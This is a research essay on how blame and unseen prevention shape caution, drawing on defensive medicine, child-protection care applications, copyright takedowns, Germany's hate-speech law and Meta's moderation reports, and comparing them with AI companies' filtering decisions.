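Organizations can neglect prevention even when nobody is afraid of blame. An engineer at an auto company summed up the problem in the words that Repenning and Sterman (2001) used as the title of their article, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They had studied how more than a dozen companies tried to improve the way they worked. In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, which includes things like well-maintained machines and sound designs. Time spent on improvement raises capability, but only after a delay. Cutting that time frees up hours immediately, while capability takes a while to decline.

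A manager who demands more output therefore sees results quickly. Suppose the team has to find six more hours of work per person each week. Two come from shorter breaks and less web surfing, and four from skipping maintenance and training. The manager cannot see where the hours came from, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. Months later the machines break down more often and output falls. The manager, believing that pressure works, applies more of it. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Companies in the trap promote people who rescue projects from a crisis, and these people then favor others like themselves.

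A safety team could fall into the same trap. If harmful answers are in the news, staff can widen a filter that afternoon, whereas teaching the AI to handle the subject well may take months. If a new problem comes up every week, the team never gets to the slower work. However, the model of this trap is based on case studies, mostly of companies trying to meet production targets, and a safety team can postpone maintaining its filters just as easily as improving the AI's answers.

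Voters seem to treat governments in much the same way. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in each county with its results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but on average gained none where it had spent more on preparing for disasters.

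Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Such a high return is possible because disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year, about 85 times the spending on preparedness, so even a small percentage reduction was worth a lot. Officials at the federal disaster agency told the researchers that the focus had shifted to relief partly because, after events such as Hurricane Andrew, critics had concentrated on failures to help victims.

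*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found in two large national surveys that most Americans preferred spending on prevention to spending on relief, even when it meant higher taxes, and were more likely to reward a hypothetical candidate for it. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. The researchers suggest that voters would reward prevention if they knew about it, but that they mostly hear about relief because it follows events already in the news. Politicians may make this worse by underestimating the public's interest in prevention and not publicizing their work on it. If the researchers are right, the two studies are compatible, because voters can value prevention and still not reward work they haven't heard about.

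This research has different implications for safety teams before and after an incident. A block is also a form of prevention, and people are no more grateful for a working filter than for a working levee. If the same pattern holds for AI companies, they will underinvest in both filters and better answers until something goes wrong. After an incident, however, a new block works more like disaster relief, because it is a quick, visible response to something people have just read about, and executives can announce it while the story is still in the news.

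### The Baby P effect

In November 2008 the British press reported the case of Peter Connelly, a small child known at first only as Baby P. He had died after months of abuse at home, although social workers visited regularly and he had a formal child protection plan. Newspapers and politicians blamed the social worker and the managers by name.

When social workers in England fear for a child, they can support the family, or the local council can apply to a court for a care order, which gives the council parental responsibility and lets it decide where the child will live. The Independent's *'Baby P effect' causes sharp rise in care applications* reported that councils made 369 of these applications between 10 and 20 November 2008, up from 292 in the same days of 2007. The danger to children in England cannot have risen by a quarter in a few days. Staff now faced more blame for missing a case,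 so the rise is good evidence that they respond to the risk of being blamed.

Some of the first surge may have been a backlog. Applications in the year to March 2009 were only 2.6% above the year before, which suggests that councils made unusually few in the months before the scandal, perhaps because new court rules in April 2008 called for better-prepared cases. But the rise continued long after any backlog should have cleared.

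| Year (April to March) | Care applications | Change from 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 6,323 | |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 | +2.6% |
| 2009–10 | 8,832 | +39.7% |
| 2010–11 | 9,204 | +45.6% |
| 2011–12 | 10,218 | +61.6% |

The figures come from Guy, Blessington and Green (2012), *Three weeks in November... three years on*, a study by Cafcass, the public body that represents children in these cases. Cafcass gives each child a guardian, an experienced social worker who examines the council's plan and advises the court. The researchers asked 203 guardians about 247 applications from November 2011. Many guardians attributed the continuing rise to Baby P, and some described social workers as more risk-averse.

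Guardians judged 4% of the applications premature, 67% well timed and 29% late. If fear had driven councils to overreact, guardians should have judged many premature. In an earlier survey of applications from the weeks after the scandal, they judged only 2% premature and 44% late, although just a fifth of the guardians replied. The 2012 study also found that councils were acting earlier. The share of children continuously involved with social services for more than five years before the application fell from 36% to 9%.

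Guardians thought there was a workable alternative to court in 15% of the 2011 cases, most often a stronger protection plan, a family meeting or parenting classes. These are less visible kinds of help, so the 15% figure is the study's closest measure of needless blocking. About 38% of the applications in 2011–12 were in excess of the 2007–08 number. Even if every case with an alternative was among these extra applications, guardians would still have seen no other option in more than half of them.

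The evidence therefore suggests that at least most of the increase was an overdue correction. Councils seem to have been waiting too long to act before the scandal, and fear of blame pushed them toward a better threshold. In the earlier formula, they had been acting as if they bore too small a share of the harm from a missed case.

The main weakness is that the guardians' own idea of a timely application may have shifted along with everyone else's, since they are social workers too and had lived through the same scandal. A follow-up study gives some reason to suspect this. Cafcass' *Three weeks in November five years on* (2014) reports that applications reached a new high in 2012–13 before falling slightly. Yet guardians now judged 39% of applications late, and Family Law's *Research shows social workers are taking the right actions* gives guardians' lower tolerance for delay as one explanation.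 None of the surveys followed the children to see whether they were better off.

The surge also delayed the appointment of guardians for children already in the system. Cafcass received 590 applications in November 2008 and 714 in December, and a smaller share of children got a guardian within two days, CYP Now reported in *"Baby P effect" leads to independent guardian delays*. A council that applies for a care order too readily still has to persuade a guardian and a judge, who can refuse. By contrast, usually nobody reviews a chatbot's refusal to answer a harmless question.

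## What does defensive medicine show about fear of blame?

The Baby P scandal affected every English council at once, so researchers had no unaffected councils to compare them with. American medicine offers better tests. States have changed the rules for suing physicians at different times, and hospitals and insurers keep detailed records of treatment, so researchers can compare physicians who treat similar patients but face different risks of a lawsuit. Defensive medicine, which is care that a physician chooses mainly to avoid a lawsuit, is therefore the best-measured case of people responding to blame.

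*How Do Changes in Medical Malpractice Liability Laws Affect Health Care Spending* (Stockley, 2019), a working paper from the US Congressional Budget Office, describes two forms of defensive medicine. In assurance behavior, physicians order unnecessary tests that a court might mistake for good care. In avoidance behavior, they withhold appropriate care because a bad result might look like their fault. For instance, a surgeon might choose a milder treatment or turn away a patient who seems likely to sue.

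Avoidance resembles blocking more closely than extra testing does, since the physician refuses someone who needs help. But researchers know much more about the extra tests, because each test produces a bill, while a patient whom a surgeon declined to see may not appear in an insurer's data.

### What physicians report

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania physicians in six specialties at high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. Fox News' *Doctors' Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care* reported that 93% practiced defensive medicine, and 92% ordered unnecessary tests, procedures or referrals. Some also avoided patients with complex medical problems, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005).

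Pennsylvania was unusual. According to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, the researchers chose it because malpractice claims and rising premiums had hit it particularly hard, and several insurers had recently left. Surveys in places with less malpractice pressure also produce high figures, however. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (2026), a study of emergency physicians in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis that put the worldwide share at about three-quarters.

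The more serious problem is that these figures count physicians rather than decisions, so they can be high even if most care has nothing to do with lawsuits. A physician who occasionally orders a needless scan counts the same as one who orders them every day. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* (2026), 84.4% of 211 physicians reported defensive practice, but their average score for how much they did it was 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A 2019 review, *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review*, cites an estimate that 2.9% of the cost of inpatient care is purely defensive and another 10.1% is somewhat defensive.

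Motives are also hard to report accurately. A physician may order a scan to be thorough, please the patient, earn a fee and avoid a lawsuit, without knowing which reason was decisive. Physicians facing high malpractice premiums also had an interest in showing that lawsuits were wasteful.

Records of physicians' decisions avoid some of these problems. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* (2023) found that emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain where malpractice claims were more common. However, claims and admissions both fell between 2008 and 2017, so part of the association may come from two unrelated trends.

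### States that limited lawsuits

Many US states have capped the damages that a patient can win in a lawsuit. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used such reforms to test whether physicians treat patients differently when they have less to fear from being sued. The study followed elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program, who had serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. It compared trends in states that had passed reforms with those in states that had not.

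Caps and other direct limits on liability lowered medical spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999), a later account, reports that spending fell more among patients with the less severe of the two heart conditions in the study. This fits the theory, because fear can influence a physician more when the case for intensive treatment is doubtful.

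Kessler also estimates that the treatment prompted by fear of lawsuits cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived the year. The extra care may therefore have done some good, but at a very high price.

Kessler attributes the waste to insurance. Malpractice insurance pays the damages, and its price depends little on the physician's record. Health insurance pays for the extra tests. In the earlier formula, the physician therefore bears little of either loss, and is too cautious if *b* is smaller than *a*. Kessler notes that the same insurance could also lead to too little caution, if malpractice coverage protected physicians so well that *a* became smaller than *b*.

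### Patients who cannot sue

A cap on damages makes a lawsuit less expensive but does not prevent one. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied a setting where some patients cannot sue. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue for malpractice when military physicians treat them on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their family members, who use the same military insurance, can sue in either place.

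Frakes and Gruber also compared family members' care on and off base, because the hospitals might differ in ways besides immunity from lawsuits, which would distort a comparison of active-duty patients alone. As an invented example, suppose care on base costs 8% less than care off base for active-duty patients and 3% less for family members. The 3% would reflect differences between the hospitals, and the remaining 5 percentage points would be the effect of immunity.

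The researchers' actual estimate was also about 5%, from records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. They got a similar result when some base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go to places where they gained the right to sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the largest difference was in diagnostic testing, which was 22% lower for patients who could not sue.

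Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients who could not sue, including in deaths and hospital readmissions. They call the evidence on spending "suggestive", and NBER advises care in applying it elsewhere because active-duty patients are healthier than most people and military physicians are more likely to receive a salary. But the salaries make the study more relevant to AI companies, whose staff also earn no fee for each precaution. Physicians on a base seem to have ordered more tests for patients who could sue, even though many of these physicians earned nothing extra from the tests.

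The 5% estimate measures the effect of lawsuits, not of blame in general. A military physician who misses a tumor may still have to face the patient and a disciplinary board.

### Evidence that caps save little

Other researchers have challenged the result for heart patients. Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, re-examined the caps of the 1980s and also studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. According to the Cato Institute's summary, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine, Revisited*, they found a similar fall in spending after the 1980s caps when they used control variables similar to Kessler and McClellan's. When they added more controls, the fall shrank almost to zero.

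The later caps did not significantly change Medicare's spending on hospitals, and its spending on physicians' services rose by 4% to 5%. Total Medicare spending rose by 1% to 3%, but this increase was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. The researchers also studied paid malpractice claims nationwide from 1992 to 2012. Spending on physicians' services tended to rise where claims became less frequent.

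A rise in spending is plausible because physicians who worry less about lawsuits may order fewer needless tests but accept more high-risk patients. They may also perform more profitable but unwise procedures that the threat of a lawsuit had discouraged. Stockley lists both possibilities and notes that spending data rarely show whether the additional care was appropriate. The additional care could therefore offset the savings from fewer unnecessary tests, and total spending would barely change even if fear had influenced many decisions.

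Stockley's own analysis of Medicare found signs of this kind of offset. Caps seemed to reduce spending on acute hospital care, but spending rose by more on other services, mainly home health care, hospices and skilled nursing facilities. For privately insured patients, Stockley judges that caps lower spending by about 1%. Older patients are much less likely to sue, so their physicians may have been less afraid of lawsuits even before the caps.

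Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed the debate in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and reached a conclusion closer to Kessler and McClellan's. They conclude that most of the evidence shows caps reduce health care use and spending without harming patients. The exceptions are obstetrics and diagnostic testing, where the evidence does not show such a reduction.

The exception for diagnostic testing is hard to reconcile with the 22% gap in the military study. Physicians may fear the lawsuit itself more than the size of the award, in which case a cap on awards would have little effect on their behavior and immunity would have a large one. Kessler's later work with McClellan gives this some support. They simulated reforms that no state had tried and estimated that cutting the burden of legal defense by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment for elderly heart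 patients by about 6%, and that resolving claims six months sooner would reduce hospital costs by 2.8%.

Estimates of the national cost of defensive medicine are fairly modest. Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent* (2010) reported that Mello and colleagues put it at $45.6 billion in 2008, about 2% of US health spending. Some supporters of reform at the time blamed the liability system for as much as 10%. The estimate was also eight times the $5.7 billion paid to patients in malpractice claims, so the response to lawsuits may cost far more than the lawsuits themselves. But the researchers warned that the figures for defensive medicine relied on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations", according to the trade publication McKnight's.

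### Does defensive practice protect the physician?

Fear of lawsuits would be a poor reason to take extra precautions if those precautions did not prevent lawsuits. In *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims*, Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues (2015) examined whether they do, using more than 18 million hospital admissions in Florida between 2000 and 2009. They ranked 24,637 physicians within their specialties by average hospital charges per patient, adjusted for diagnosis and other patient characteristics, and then checked how often treatment in the following year led to a malpractice claim.

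Physicians whose patients had higher charges faced fewer malpractice claims in all seven specialties, though the difference in family medicine could have been due to chance. Among internists, the lowest-spending fifth had a 1.5% chance of a claim, compared with 0.3% for the highest-spending fifth. Charges for the highest-spending group's patients averaged $39,379 per admission, about twice the average for the lowest-spending group's.

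Similarly, after adjustment for differences between patients, obstetricians who performed the most caesarean deliveries had a 2.7% chance of a claim, compared with 5.7% for those who performed the fewest. The pattern also held in comparisons of the same obstetrician in different years, which makes it less likely that a permanent difference between obstetricians, such as a better bedside manner, explains the result.

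Jena and colleagues did not know exactly how ill the patients were, but physicians with sicker patients would probably have both higher charges and more bad outcomes, which should have led to more claims rather than fewer. A bigger uncertainty is why claims fell. More tests may have prevented mistakes, in which case fear of lawsuits did some good, or they may only have persuaded patients and juries that the physician was thorough. Either explanation makes extra spending attractive to physicians.

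Researchers also disagree about whether the physicians who get sued are the negligent ones. Kessler cites older research in which only one in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of compensated cases contained no evidence of negligence. If lawsuits were that arbitrary, physicians would learn little from them about how to practice well. But *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) found that, among all 881,876 licensed US physicians, those with one paid claim were almost four times as likely to have a new one within five years as those with none. Some of this difference may arise because some physicians treat riskier patients, but paid claims do not seem to be random.

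### Fear when little money is at stake

*Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) provides evidence that physicians respond to more than the financial cost of a lawsuit, so the medical evidence may also be relevant to salaried staff who never pay damages. Fang, Li and Xiang linked health insurance records from a Chinese city to every malpractice lawsuit there. After a lawsuit, physicians became more conservative and turned away high-risk patients, according to another version of the paper, *Fear and Risk Perception*. American spending data capture this kind of avoidance poorly.

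Physicians reacted about as strongly when their hospital won a lawsuit as when it lost. They reacted far more strongly after someone assaulted a colleague, even though physicians pay no damages after an assault. Physicians at hospitals with many past lawsuits also reacted as much as those at hospitals with few, although they should have learned less from one more case. Fang and colleagues conclude that fear and distress, rather than money or a new estimate of the risk, drove most of the response. The response faded within eight weeks.

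Physicians may also protect themselves earlier, by limiting the treatments they can choose from. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) models a physician who expects others to compare the result with what would have worked best in hindsight. The physician has private information, such as a clinical impression, that is hard to prove later.

In one example, a patient is equally likely to be one of two types, and the physician sees a test report that is right 60% of the time. With two standard treatments available, the average benefit is 6. Adding an experimental treatment raises it to 6.5, because the treatment works very well for one type of patient and the physician uses it only after a favorable report. But it also raises the best result achievable with perfect hindsight, from 8 to 10. The average shortfall for which critics can blame the physician therefore grows from 2 to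 3.5. If *K* is the weight that the physician gives to this criticism, the choice is between

*6 − 2K* and *6.5 − 3.5K*

In this model, the physician and patient want the same result, but the physician leaves out the experimental treatment when *K* is more than one-third, even though patients would do better with it. The physician always picks the best remaining treatment, so an observer who checked only the final choice would find nothing wrong.

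### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The incentives of physicians and AI safety staff differ most in who faces the lawsuit and who loses money.

| | Physician orders an extra test | Physician turns away a patient | Safety team blocks a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a missed harm in court | The physician, usually with insurance | The physician, if the patient stays and does badly | Usually the company, rarely its staff |
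| Effect of caution on income | Often an additional fee | Often a lost fee | Possible lost revenue for the company, seldom any direct change in staff pay |
| Who bears the cost of needless caution | Mostly the health insurer | The patient | The user, and the company if the user leaves |

Extra testing is a poor guide to how much AI companies will block, because it often earns the physician money as well as protecting them, while a company that blocks too many requests loses customers. Executives have good reason to notice that loss, which raises *b* for the company in the formula and pushes it toward allowing more. Avoidance is a better comparison, because a physician in private practice who turns away a patient gives up a fee. The Chinese study suggests that fear can still outweigh the lost income, at least for a few weeks.

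AI safety reviewers' lack of personal liability makes the comparison with doctors weaker but still useful. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, surveyed 153 people twice and found that those who felt insecure in their jobs made more defensive decisions, while those who felt safe taking risks with colleagues made fewer. A safety reviewer who expects to lose their job over an incident has a reason to be cautious even without the threat of a lawsuit, though fear of losing it over a delayed launch encourages less caution.

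Fear may also have longer-lasting effects in software. Frightened physicians in the Chinese study returned to their usual practice within eight weeks without any rule change. But a filter that a team widens after a bad news story stays wide until someone decides to narrow it, and that person may be held responsible for the next incident.

Cheung and Wang's model suggests another reason a safety team might neglect harm reduction. If a team builds a system that detects users in danger and offers them tailored help, critics can ask after any tragedy why the system did not step in. A team that never builds one avoids that question, though critics may still ask why it built nothing. The model is about hindsight in general, so whether safety teams behave this way is an open question.

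Reducing blame could backfire at AI companies for the same reason that spending on physicians' services may have risen after the later caps. The threat of a lawsuit encourages needless precautions, but it also discourages profitable risks. Protecting an AI company from blame might therefore lead to fewer pointless refusals but also to hastier launches.

The finding that patients did no worse with less testing is the hardest to apply to AI. Frakes and Gruber could look for harm in millions of records because deaths and readmissions are common in hospitals. The same method could work for everyday chatbot answers about health or voting. But it could not show that a company can safely relax its filters on biological weapons, because a misuse that might happen once in decades and kill thousands would almost certainly be missing from the data.

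## What does content moderation show about counting removals?

The work of social media companies is much closer to an AI safety team's than medicine is. These companies decide which posts to block, and for years they have published counts of what they removed. Their experience shows what such counts can leave out, and what happens when governments punish one kind of mistake more than the other.

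### How platforms moderate and what they count

On Facebook, moderation starts when a user reports a post or an automated system flags it. If the company is confident that the post breaks its rules, it removes the post. If it is less sure, it can send the post to a human reviewer or demote it, leaving it online but showing it to fewer people. Users can usually appeal a removal, and the company restores posts that it removed by mistake.

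Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which covers Facebook and Instagram, gives several figures for each type of violation. The simplest is "content actioned", the number of items Meta removed or covered with a warning. Meta's *Content actioned* cautions against treating this number as a measure of success. If spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link, Meta can find the link, remove all the posts and report an enormous spike. The spike mostly reflects a clumsy attack, and it would be just as large if hardly anyone had seen the posts.

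Another figure is the proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, this rose from 23.6% when the company began reporting it to more than 97% by 2021. The rate leaves out posts that were never removed, so it doesn't show how much of the hate speech Facebook caught. A platform that removes 970 hateful posts on its own and 30 after user reports has a proactive rate of 97%, whether it missed ten others or ten million. If it then makes the report button harder to find and, as a result, removes only 10 posts after reports, its rate rises to 99%.

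Prevalence is the share of what users actually see that is harmful. Facebook (2019) explained the choice by pointing out that content does harm by being seen, and that a few posts go viral while others reach nobody. The company estimates prevalence from a sample of views, and in 2021 it put hate speech at about 5 views in every 10,000. An invented example shows how far this measure can diverge from a count of removals:

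| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Removed, after 10 views each | 8,000 | 45,000 |
| Missed, with 210 views each | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Views of harmful posts | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Prevalence, out of 1 billion views | 0.05% | 0.15% |

In the second year the platform removes more than five times as many posts and catches 90% of them instead of 80%, yet users see three times as much harm. If the platform had also demoted the 2,000 posts it failed to remove in the first year, halving the views of each, prevalence that year would have been 0.029% with the same number of removals. Demotion is a form of harm reduction, but a team judged by its count of removals would get no credit for using it well.

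*Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) called prevalence the most important measure and the one Facebook used internally. Rosen, a Facebook vice president, was responding to press reports based on leaked documents, and prevalence was a flattering figure at the time, but the company had also argued for it two years earlier. If its managers did judge their staff by prevalence, that is evidence against the idea that large companies inevitably reward whatever is easiest to count.

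Prevalence can mislead too, because the company judges harm by its own rules and can lower the figure by permitting a type of post, without changing what anyone sees. The measure also leaves out posts removed by mistake, so a platform that deleted everything would have a prevalence of zero.

### A public record of every removal

The EU's Digital Services Act has made individual removals much easier to inspect. A platform that restricts a post or an account must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automation and explain how the user can seek redress. Platforms also submit their statements to a public database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) contrasts this daily record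 of individual decisions with the platforms' transparency reports, which give only periodic totals.

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used 1.58 billion of these statements to examine whether the eight largest social media platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They looked for changes in the number of restrictions and in the delay between a post and its restriction, and examined the largest daily spikes. They found no meaningful change that they could tie to the elections.

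However, the researchers could not tell whether the platforms had done nothing special or the database had failed to show what they did. Over eight months, TikTok submitted 646 million statements and X submitted 628,000. X reported the delay as exactly zero days, which is hard to believe. When TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on one day in May, the reasons it gave were too generic to show why. A platform could also have protected voters without restricting anyone, such as by pointing them to official information, but this produces no statement of reasons. The researchers therefore could not say, even with more than a billion moderation records, whether the platforms had made the elections any safer.

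### Copyright notices

In 1998, the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made it much more expensive for online services to leave up pirated work than to remove lawful work by mistake. Copyright holders can send a takedown notice to a service that hosts a pirated copy of their work. If the service removes the copy promptly, it is safe from liability for its users' piracy, but if it leaves the copy up, it risks damages of up to $150,000 per work. A service that removes something lawful risks very little, because the person who posted it would have to meet a high legal standard to win a lawsuit.

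Suppose a needless removal costs the service $50 in lost goodwill, and wrongly leaving a work online costs it the full $150,000. Under the earlier threshold formula, a service that considers only its own losses would remove anything with more than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being pirated.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). Most of the services said they removed material even when they were unsure the claim was valid, and four said they removed everything they received a notice about. One service had a review board for borderline notices and called each decision to reject one "betting the company". These services were describing their own motives, as the German managers did when they reported their defensive decisions.

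The researchers also examined a random sample from 108 million takedown requests, most of which concerned Google's web search. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and in about one in 25 the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions. One person sent 53% of that sample, and all of those requests were probably invalid. Without that sender, the share of requests raising serious questions would have been about 36%.

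These percentages describe requests, not removals, and a questionable request may still be valid. A post on a University of Akron blog called the study overblown and its data incomplete. Google paid for part of the research and has an interest in showing that takedown requests are unreliable, although Urban and colleagues state that no funder directed the work or reviewed the results before publication. The interviews provide better evidence that the law encouraged services to remove too much than the samples provide about how many lawful works disappeared.

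Services with loyal communities and a manageable number of notices were more willing to reject doubtful notices or ask senders to withdraw them. They cared about their users' freedom of expression, and several also pointed out that users who felt wronged could go elsewhere. The law lets users contest a removal by sending a counter-notice, but services described the procedure as impractical, and the researchers found no use of it in either sample.

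### Germany's fines for hate speech

Germany put similar pressure on social media companies in 2017 with its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). From January 2018, a large platform could be fined up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) treats the law as a tax on the hate speech that a platform leaves up. Such a tax gives the platform no reason to keep a lawful post that somebody has reported.

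How much lawful speech companies removed because of the law is disputed, partly because its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' own rules. Companies typically checked a reported post against those rules first and could delete it worldwide if it broke them. They checked it against the German criminal code only if it passed. Company rules forbid much that German law allows, so many deleted posts would have been lawful even if no company had feared a fine. A high share of lawful posts among the deletions is therefore poor evidence that the law caused excessive removal, unless one also knows what the companies would have deleted without it.

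The benefits are easier to estimate. Jiménez Durán and colleagues collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee, and scored them with a Google tool that predicts what share of readers would find a text offensive. After the law, scores fell relative to other users by 19% among users whose earlier tweets had been especially toxic, and by 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD. The 5% figure may be more reliable, because users selected for unusually toxic tweets might have become less toxic even without the law. The study included only tweets that were still online, so the fall reflects both deleted tweets and users who became more careful.

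The researchers then examined 10,080 incidents directed at refugees, mostly damage to their homes. If online hate encouraged these incidents, the law should have reduced them most where many people followed the AfD on Facebook. As predicted, incidents fell by 1% relative to other municipalities in those with one standard deviation more AfD followers per resident. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys detected no improvement in social media users' attitudes toward refugees. The law therefore seems to have made attacks harder to organize without changing attitudes.

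A second analysis compared Germany with a weighted combination of 21 other countries whose hate crime figures had followed a similar path before the law. It suggests that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. Refugee arrivals had fallen sharply by then, which could have reduced attacks on its own. However, before the law, incidents had followed similar trends in places with many and few AfD followers, so the fall in arrivals is a less likely explanation for the difference between those places afterwards.

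These results count against the view that visible removals are mainly for show. The German government made it expensive to miss hateful posts, companies removed more of them, and fewer people were attacked. Jiménez Durán and colleagues did not measure how much the law restricted free speech. They found that the number of tweets about refugees held steady and that the affected platforms gained about 8% more users than they otherwise would have, so the law does not seem to have driven people away from the subject or the platforms. But a small group of users could have lost lawful posts without noticeably changing either figure.

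### Asking people to reconsider

In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) acknowledge that removing posts may distort online speech, and suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead. Twitter had already tried the simpler approach of asking users to soften their own wording. When users tried to send a reply that Twitter's software rated as offensive, a prompt showed them the text and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

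*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested the prompt in a six-week randomized trial of 219,052 users who had each written at least one such reply in English. Only half of them saw prompts. Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers examined 100 of the edited replies and judged 37 less offensive than the original. In another 18, the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

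Even so, users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20 in the other group. Both groups sent about the same number of replies in total, so the prompts did not discourage users from joining conversations. Prompted users were also 13% less likely to write five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. Other people's responses to the prompted tweets were slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9% compared with 3.1%.

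All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. The software that decided which replies were offensive enough for a prompt also measured the outcome, so some of the improvement may come from insults that the software no longer recognized. Users also became more likely to send their replies unchanged as they saw more prompts, so the benefit might shrink over time.

A team would find it hard to take credit for this result. The difference between the groups amounts to about 44,000 fewer offensive replies, but nobody could identify which replies the prompt had prevented, and Twitter could detect the difference only by withholding the prompt from 109,551 people. Successful prompts also leave moderators with fewer posts to remove, so a team judged by its removals would appear to be doing less. Companies tried the idea anyway. Katsaros and colleagues list Instagram, YouTube and TikTok among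 the platforms with similar prompts, though they note that none had published detailed findings on whether they worked.

### Meta's change of course

In January 2025 Meta announced that it had been removing too much content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind the announcement. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of pieces of content every day, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its responses to large spam attacks.

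Meta began to rely more on users to report less serious violations, and concentrated its automated searches on illegal content and the most serious harms. While it worked on automated systems that made too many mistakes, it switched them off. It also required more confidence before removing a post, and in some cases more than one review. In terms of the formula, this raised the value of *p* at which Meta blocks. At the same time, Meta dropped several rules restricting posts about immigration and gender, and moved to replace fact-checkers with notes that users write and rate.

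eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that after its moderation pullback, Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence.

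By Meta's own measure, prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. For hate speech this is less reassuring than it sounds, because posts that the new rules allow no longer count. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was the clearest exception:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
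| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect how staff label the sample |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, but it is unclear how much of this Meta caused, and outsiders cannot check most of the company's explanations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase directly to the changes that reduced mistakes, and adds that the company took further steps to limit it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the change in labeling makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the fall in late 2025, which suggests that better detection can undo some of the damage.

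Meta reported that it had halved the number of moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and later that it had cut them by more than 75%. Like a count of removals, a count of mistakes doesn't by itself show whether moderation has become more accurate, because a company can halve its mistakes by removing half as many posts with the same error rate.

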